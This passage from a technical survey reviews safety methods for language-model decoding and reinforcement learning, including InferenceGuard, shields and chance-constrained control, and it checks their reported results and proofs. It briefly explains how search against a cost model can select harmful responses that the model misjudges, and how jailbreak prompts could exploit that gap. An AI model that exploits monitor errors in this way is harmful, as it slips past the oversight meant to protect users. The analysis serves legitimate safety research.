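| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.04% | 71 | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

A fifth method, RE-Control, adjusts the model's internal states and hardly changed the safety rate of either model.

The cleanest evidence for the budget construction comes from the baselines, since the two versions of Best-of-N use the same number of samples and differ only in how they choose among them. The budget rule gave a higher safety rate and a higher reward on both models, with both Best-of-N and beam search. However, $\lambda$ was fixed, whereas a full Lagrangian method would adjust it until the constraint held.

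The results also show that a lower average harm score does not guarantee that more responses stay within the budget. On Alpaca, Lagrangian Best-of-N with 500 samples had an average harm score of −1.27, but only 52% of its responses were within the budget. InferenceGuard without the critic had a higher average score of −0.63, but 88% of its responses were within the budget.

InferenceGuard's advantage over beam search on Alpaca seems to come mainly from the second round of sampling. Judging by the listed settings, that round is the only difference between beam search with the budget rule and InferenceGuard without the critic, and it raised the safety rate from 59% to 88%. Adding the critic raised it by another three percentage points.

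The safety on Alpaca came with a loss of reward. With the critic, InferenceGuard scored 6.81, which was 18% less than beam search with the budget rule but more than the unchanged model. On Beaver the difference was negligible. Ji and colleagues claim the highest reward there, but their table lists 10.31 for beam search and 10.27 for InferenceGuard. Response time was the larger drawback, at about 65 times that of the unchanged Alpaca and over 30 times that of the unchanged Beaver.

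### Probability one and probability approaching one

Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", but their proof of Theorem 2 establishes a probability of exactly one for the exact optimum. InferenceGuard doesn't compute this optimum. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{577}$ texts of 128 tokens, and the search examines at most a few hundred continuations at each block. If no continuation passes after the second round, the search continues from the ones that failed, so InferenceGuard can return a response that it has already identified as over the budget.

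On Alpaca, about one response in eleven exceeded the budget. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to the algorithm. The failures are probably not due to prompts without a safe response, because a model can easily achieve high safety by not answering, as a comment announcing the method on the Hugging Face page of *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* points out. The exact optimum would do this if nothing better were available.

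"Approaching one" might describe what happens as a search draws more samples. If each sample is safe with probability $p>0$, then $N$ independent samples are all unsafe with probability $(1-p)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. But $p$ varies between prompts. Best-of-N with the budget rule failed on 40% of prompts with 200 samples and on 34% with 500. If every prompt had the Alpaca average of 29.47%, 200 samples would all be unsafe with probability about $10^{-30}$. For about a third of the prompts, safe responses are so rare that 500 samples usually don't include one.

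A simple change could guarantee that every response is within the budget, as scored by the cost model. The program could check that a fixed refusal is within the budget for the current prompt, and return it whenever the search finds nothing that is. The guarantee would hold as long as the refusal always passes this check. Some prompts that now get a response slightly over the budget would get the refusal instead.

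The 100% safety rate on Beaver, like any perfect score on a finite test, is compatible with a small violation rate. For 3,400 independent prompts, the upper bound on that rate is about one in 1,100.

### Safe according to the cost model

Even an exact solution would only guarantee that the cost model's scores add up to at most $d$. The budget of 10 is in the cost model's units and has no fixed relation to harm as people would judge it. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and compute the safety rate. The safety rate therefore measures how well the search satisfies the cost model, and any harm that the model fails to detect is also missing from the results.

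Searching also makes the cost model's errors more important. Suppose the language model gives only harmful responses to some prompt and the cost model wrongly accepts 1% of them. With 128 independent samples, the probability that it accepts at least one is $1-0.99^{128}\approx72\%$, and a search for an accepted response will then return a harmful one. A cost model that is accurate on ordinary responses can therefore be much less reliable on responses selected with its help. Measuring this effect would require people, or a cost model not used in the search, to judge the selected responses. The paper prints a few examples but doesn't report such a test.

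The examples show that text can satisfy the cost model without being useful. Asked how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, Alpaca with ARGS and the cost model produced a sentence that begins "There has yet, to date, been nobody who has demonstrated any knowledge" and never makes a point. This method had a safety rate of 82% on Alpaca and a reward near zero. InferenceGuard's examples are much better, but some are clumsy, such as "there is no way to make someone else feel about themselves".

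The second round of sampling may contribute to this, because it excludes all tokens that the failed continuations had at the same position, and these are usually the most likely ones. Ji and colleagues argue that sampling from the original model keeps the output close to its normal distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Picking one of 128 complete samples raises this divergence by at most $\log128\approx4.9$, but excluding tokens with a combined probability of 99% would add $\log100\approx4.6$ at a single position.

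The construction needs non-negative safety costs, and Ji and colleagues assume them, but most of the average costs they report from the cost model are negative. If the running total includes negative scores, harmless text can refill the budget, like the petrol station in the earlier example, and checking the total only at the end of each block can miss a violation in between. The reported averages may be on a different scale from the running total. Base Alpaca has an average cost of 1.33, yet 70% of its responses exceed 10. If both figures measured the same quantity, the other 30% would have to average below about −19.

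Discounting causes a smaller discrepancy. According to the appendix, the remaining budget can only decrease, but with the discount factor of 0.999 used to train the critic, a budget of 10 grows to 11.4 over 128 harmless tokens.

Ji and colleagues leave to future work the study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful output. In the theory, a jailbreak is a starting state like any other, and the exact optimum satisfies the constraint from every starting state where this is possible. An attacker can exploit differences between the theory and the actual system by using prompts for which safe samples are rare or the cost model is wrong.

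No independent replication or test on newer models seems to have appeared by October 2026. Both models in the experiments are small by current standards, and their responses had at most 128 tokens, while recent models may generate thousands before they answer. Many recent models also use tools such as web search or a command line. With tools, the next state depends on the tool's output as well as the chosen token, so transitions are not deterministic. A search would have to consider every output that has positive probability, because an action that is harmless with one output may exceed the budget with another.

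## Shields and constraints that allow a small probability of violation (to 2026)

An agent trained with a penalty learns to avoid violations by experiencing them. If we already know which actions are unsafe, we can remove them before learning starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this with a *shield*, a program between the agent and its environment. The shield blocks every action after which it could no longer guarantee safety, and leaves all other decisions to the agent.

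### Blocking unsafe actions in advance

The designer supplies a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The rule is a finite automaton that follows the run and enters an error state when the run breaks the rule. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the automaton's state records how long ago the valve last changed setting.

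The shield's algorithm finds all states from which the agent can obey the rule whatever the model allows the environment to do. It again uses the trimming procedure, this time on combined states of the automaton and the model. The tank has 602 such states. The shield then allows an action only if every possible outcome is among the states found. For example, it blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow add 6 litres, which would fill the tank from 94.

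The same scheme can handle a damage budget by using an automaton that counts damage. When damage comes in whole units, this gives the minimal-budget rule of Castellano and colleagues. If damage is fractional, the designer can round it up, which keeps the automaton finite and the shield safe.

As with trimming, the result is an ordinary MDP with bounded costs, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges on this one. If the model contains exactly the possible transitions, the optimal value equals that of the infinite-cost problem at every feasible state, and there is no penalty size to choose. In general, the agent must observe the automaton's state for the same reason it must observe its remaining budget.

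A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can wait for the agent to choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. Replacement also works for an agent that was trained without the shield. If the shield is used during training, the designer has to decide how to score a blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues try either penalizing the blocked action or giving it the reward earned by its replacement. With both methods the agent may still propose unsafe actions later, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

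In the grid-world experiments, only unshielded agents received negative rewards, and an unshielded agent with a large penalty failed to reach the highest reward. In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. Shielded agents often learned faster, partly because an agent can propose several ranked actions and learn about all the blocked ones in a single step.

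The grid-world shields used an exact model, so those tests don't show the effect of a wrong one. A model that includes too many outcomes makes the shield block safe actions, which lowers reward, while a model that omits an outcome can lead to a violation. If the environment ever does something the model rules out, the construction treats the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on.

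### Learning a limit without exceeding it

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, study an agent that must keep the safety cost of each step within a cap $\bar c$ while learning these costs from noisy observations. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, computes a cautious upper estimate of every safety cost. Working backwards from the last step, it keeps an action only if the estimate is within the cap for every possible next state and all those states still have a permitted action. The permitted actions form a shield that the agent recomputes in each episode and that usually becomes less restrictive as the estimates improve.

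The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, but the method assumes a good deal else:

- The agent knows which next states are possible after each action.
- It knows one safe policy and the safety costs of that policy.
- Transition probabilities and safety costs are linear functions of $d$ known features.
- The available actions include intermediate steps between the known safe behaviour and any other behaviour ("star convexity").
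- Rewards and later transitions change only gradually with the features.

Because safety costs change gradually, this agent can avoid the damage that the barrier learner of Castellano and colleagues could not. When the costs vary linearly, the agent can learn about actions it hasn't tried from costs below the cap, whereas damage that is either 0 or 1 gives no warning before it occurs.

Regret is the total reward lost over $K$ episodes compared with the best safe policy. For episodes of $H$ steps, Shi and colleagues prove that it is at most

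$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{dH^3\sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The slack $\Delta_c$ is the distance between the cap and the known policy's safety cost at its worst step, minus an allowance for how much the cost can vary between next states. If the known policy only just meets the cap, the agent has no room to explore and the bound is infinite.

Because the bound grows with $\sqrt K$, the average regret per episode goes to zero, but this can take very many episodes. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the regret cannot exceed $HK$. With $d=H=10$ and $\Delta_c=0.1$, ignoring the hidden factors, the bound falls below this trivial limit only after a billion episodes.

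Shi and colleagues also prove that every safe algorithm has a regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{dH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\;\frac{H}{24\,\Delta_c^2}\right\}$$

in the worst case, if $K$ is large enough. They put the gap between the two bounds at a factor of $H^2\sqrt d$, but for large $K$ it is $H^2\sqrt d/\Delta_c$. The part of the lower bound that contains $\Delta_c$ doesn't grow with $K$, so it remains open whether a small slack must slow down learning in the long run.

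The safety guarantee covers all steps of all episodes, but only with probability $1-p$ for a $p$ that the designer chooses, because the cautious estimates can be wrong. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Needed in advance | Safety during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty | how likely and how soon unsafe actions lead to violations | no guarantee |
| Barrier learner | a lower bound on the positive probabilities, to know when learning is complete | at most one unit of damage per state-action pair |
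| Shield | all possible transitions, or a cautious approximation | guaranteed if the model is right |
| LSVI-NEW | possible next states, a safe policy with slack, linear structure | guaranteed with probability $1-p$ |

### When no policy is certain to stay safe

If noise can move the system anywhere, a shield for an almost-sure constraint has to block every action. Allowing a violation probability $\varepsilon>0$ for the whole run doesn't always solve this problem. Suppose that in every safe state, whatever the agent does, it has at least a 0.1% chance of leaving the safe region at the next step. It can then stay safe with probability at least 0.9 for at most 105 steps, and over an infinite run it leaves with probability 1, so no policy can satisfy the constraint for any $\varepsilon<1$.

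An infinite run can be safe with positive probability only if the risk shrinks fast enough. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, point out that this can happen even with unbounded noise. For example, let a controlled system follow $x_{t+1}=w_tx_t$, where $w_t$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and let the safe region be $|x|\le1$. The average of $x_t^2$ is $0.25^t x_0^2$, so by Markov's inequality

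$$\mathbb P(|x_t|>1\text{ for some }t)\le\sum_{t\ge1}0.25^t x_0^2=\frac{x_0^2}{3}.$$

From $x_0=0.1$, the system leaves the safe region with probability at most 0.33%. An almost-sure constraint would be infeasible from every starting point except zero, but a constraint that allows a violation probability of $\varepsilon=1\%$ is feasible from every starting point up to 0.17.

If the agent is certain to leave the safe region eventually, it can still try to stay there as long as possible. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, measure this with an eigenvalue. For a fixed policy, take the matrix of transition probabilities between safe states only. Its rows add up to less than 1 where the agent can leave, and its largest eigenvalue $\Lambda$ is the long-run probability of surviving one more step. The probability of surviving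 $n$ steps therefore shrinks roughly like $\Lambda^n$. With two safe states and the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.49\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

the agent can leave only from the first state, with probability 1%. It spends about half its time there, so $\Lambda\approx0.995$, and it survives 1,000 steps with a probability of about 0.6%.

Lin and colleagues split the action into two parts. An "emergency" controller maximises $\Lambda$ against the worst choices of a "regular" controller, which minimises the average task cost. A Q-learning algorithm learns both, adjusting the emergency controller faster. The regular controller computes its cost as if the run never left the safe region. This cost is accurate if $\Lambda=1$. Otherwise, it describes only the runs that have stayed in the safe region so far, which become increasingly rare. The method has no parameter $\varepsilon$, so a designer can't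 ask for a particular level of safety.

### Why a shield cannot simply allow some risk

With $\varepsilon>0$, a shield that allows every action whose own risk is small can still let the total risk exceed $\varepsilon$, because risks add up along a run. *Delta-shields* work roughly this way, comparing each action's risk with that of the safest action in the same state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may take an avoidable 10% risk in each of two states and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. The agent fails with probability $1-0.9^2=19\%$ if it takes one avoidable risk and 27.1% if it takes both. With a limit of 20%, the shield can allow the second avoidable risk only if the agent declined the first, so it needs memory.

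Even unlimited memory is not enough. Heck and colleagues define a shield as any function that takes the history and the agent's proposed choice, which may be random, and returns the choice to carry out. They consider two properties:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent uses, the shielded agent reaches a bad state with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if the agent's policy already meets this limit, the shield never changes its choices.

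For $\varepsilon=0$, the classical shield has both properties. The main theorem is that for every $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a loop-free MDP with five states in which no shield has both properties.

The proof for $\varepsilon=0.5$ uses a coin flip that sends the agent to state A or B, each of which has a safe action and one that leads to certain failure. An agent that chooses failure in only one state fails half the time, which is within the limit, while an agent that chooses failure in both always fails. Suppose the agent is in A and proposes failure. The shield has to allow or block this without information about what the agent would do in B. If the shield blocks it, it interferes with an agent that would have been safe in B. If the shield allows it, it has to block failure in B, which interferes with an agent that would have been safe in A.

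When $\varepsilon=0$, safe behaviour in one branch can't compensate for any risk in another. The almost-sure constraint is stricter, but a shield can enforce it by checking one action at a time.

Heck and colleagues then construct shields that keep one of the properties and weaken the other. The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in the branches that the current run doesn't take. It adds up the extra risk of each choice so far, weighted by the probability of reaching that point, and intervenes when the sum exceeds the allowance. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it gives little protection. In the coin-flip example, failure in A gives a sum of $0.5\times1=0.5$, and so does failure in B. Each sum is within the limit, so the shield allows both failures, and the agent fails with probability one. The same happens with a limit of 1% and 100 equally likely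 branches.

The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in the unseen branches. It guarantees that the probability of violation stays within the limit, but in the example it blocks failure in both states and so uses none of the allowance.

A *saturated* shield divides the allowance between the branches in advance. For instance, it might allow failure in A with probability up to 0.3 and failure in B with probability up to 0.7. No safe shield can allow all the same policies and others too. There are many such divisions, however, and none is best for every agent. Heck and colleagues build approximations from logs of an agent's choices. They start from the classical shield and add each logged choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. An online version does the same between episodes. Updating the shield in the middle of an episode can be unsafe,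 because the shield might then use up the whole allowance in whichever branch the agent reaches.

The table gives results for agents that ignored safety. Each entry for a shield shows the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | No shield | Classical | Delta-shield | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% |
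| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79% |
| Power management, 20% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Larger drone task, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

The delta-shield did better on the drone task, where it allowed more choices and still met the limit, but it had no effect in power management. The shields built from logs always meet the limit if the model is right, but they require the exact transition probabilities, whereas a classical shield requires only a list of the possible transitions.

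### A separate allowance for each step

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the allowance over time instead of between branches. The agent learns a task policy and a backup policy trained only to avoid violations. At step $t$, the shield allows the task policy's action if taking it and then following the backup policy would lead to a violation with probability below $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

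This limits the total risk because violations can be grouped by the step at which the task policy last acted before the violation. If that was step $t$, the backup policy was in control from then on, so the probability of this case is at most $\varepsilon_t$. Summed over all steps, these bounds give at most $\varepsilon$. If the task policy never acted, the backup policy alone led to the violation, so its risk from the start has to be added to $\varepsilon$.

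This matters when some risk is unavoidable. Suppose $\varepsilon=10\%$, the first step has an unavoidable risk of 9%, and the threshold for the second step is also 9%. The shield then allows an action with an 8% risk at the second step, and the total risk is $0.09+0.91\times0.08\approx16\%$. To stay within 10%, the designer would have to subtract the unavoidable risk from $\varepsilon$ before dividing up the rest.

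Dividing $\varepsilon$ equally among time steps is also too restrictive. With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and 1,000 steps, the threshold at each step is 0.001%. If even the safest behaviour has a future risk above that threshold, the backup policy stays in control and the agent makes no progress on its task.

The method has three modes. The first uses known transition probabilities and guarantees safety from the start of training. The second estimates these probabilities from data, and the third learns the risk of each action directly, without a model. The second and third can guarantee safety only once their estimates are accurate enough. Goodall and Belardinelli report that a version with neural networks had fewer violations than similar methods, but they do not report that it eliminated them.

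### One allowance for the whole run

Planning the policy and its risk together avoids having to divide the allowance in advance. Cordiano and colleagues do this by adding three variables to the state $s_t$. With $X$ as the set of allowed states, they follow

$$\xi_{t+1}=\xi_t\,\mathbf 1(s_{t+1}\in X),\qquad \psi_{t+1}=\xi_t-\xi_{t+1},\qquad \phi_{t+1}=\gamma\,\phi_t.$$

From an allowed start, $\xi_0=1$, $\psi_0=0$ and $\phi_0=1$. The variable $\xi$ stays at 1 until the first violation and is 0 afterwards, $\psi$ is 1 only at the moment of the first violation, and $\phi_t=\gamma^t$ records the discounting. Since $\psi$ can be 1 at most once in a run, its expected sum is the probability that a violation ever occurs. The limit on this probability thus becomes a limit on an average:

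$$\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\psi_t\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns this into the dual problem

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\min_\pi\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\big(\phi_t\,c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\psi_t\big)\Big]-\lambda\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is an unconstrained one with a penalty of $\lambda$ for the first violation. The algorithm solves this problem and measures the resulting policy's violation probability, then raises $\lambda$ if that probability is above $\varepsilon$ and lowers $\lambda$ if it is below. After a violation, the constraint has no further effect, so the agent minimises only its task cost, however much more harm this causes.

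The charge isn't discounted, but savings in task cost are, so the agent becomes more careful over time. The earlier example had a choice between a safe action that costs 1 and a free action that fails with probability 0.01, with $\gamma=0.9$. After a failure, the agent can use the free action forever. For $\lambda=70$, it takes the risk at the first five steps and never again, so it fails with probability 4.9%. With the discounted penalty, it took the risk either always or never.

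Cordiano and colleagues claim that their algorithm converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the limit. The example contradicts this for $\varepsilon=3\%$. Three risky steps give a failure probability of 2.97% and four give 3.94%. The optimal policy randomises between them, so no deterministic policy is both optimal and within the limit. The algorithm's $\lambda$ moves back and forth around 79.5, where the best policy changes from four risky steps to three. The proof assumes that the failure probability converges as the algorithm runs, which it doesn't do in this example.

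### What happens as the allowance goes to zero

At $\varepsilon=0$, $\lambda$ no longer has to take an exact value. In the example, every $\lambda$ above 109 makes the safe policy optimal. But the general theory no longer applies. Cordiano and colleagues' proof that the dual problem has the same optimal value as the original uses policies with a violation probability strictly below $\varepsilon$, and, as with the zero bounds discussed earlier, there are none. A finite multiplier may still exist.

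For small positive $\varepsilon$, the proof works but the multiplier $\lambda$ can become large. If some policy is perfectly safe, the optimal $\lambda$ is at most $c_{\max}/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon)$, and this bound goes to infinity as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. But in the finite example, $\lambda$ never has to exceed 109. In the earlier example with task cost $1-a$ and failure probability $a^2$, $\lambda$ grows without limit, as it did with the discounted penalty.

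Even there, the undiscounted penalty makes failure less likely. With a discounted penalty of $n=100$ per step, worth about 900 at the time of the failure, the agent is certain to fail eventually. If it instead faces a single undiscounted penalty of 1,000, it reduces its risk at every step, and its probability of ever failing is about 1.3 in a million.

The algorithm can be slow for $\varepsilon=0$, because the multiplier $\lambda$ never falls and rises in proportion to the remaining risk. In the finite example, the risk is 1% while $\lambda$ is between 98 and 109. With step sizes of $1/k$, which satisfy the convergence conditions, raising $\lambda$ by 1 in this range multiplies the number of iterations by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. Larger step sizes would avoid this, but the designer has to know how large they need to be.

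Small risks are also hard to measure. Cordiano and colleagues run a numerical test in which a vehicle steers around an obstacle with $\varepsilon=10\%$, and they estimate the risk of each action from 400 samples of the noise. If an action's risk were 0.1%, none of the 400 samples would show a violation about two times out of three. This may not matter much when the allowed risk is 10%, but a very small allowance requires correspondingly more samples.
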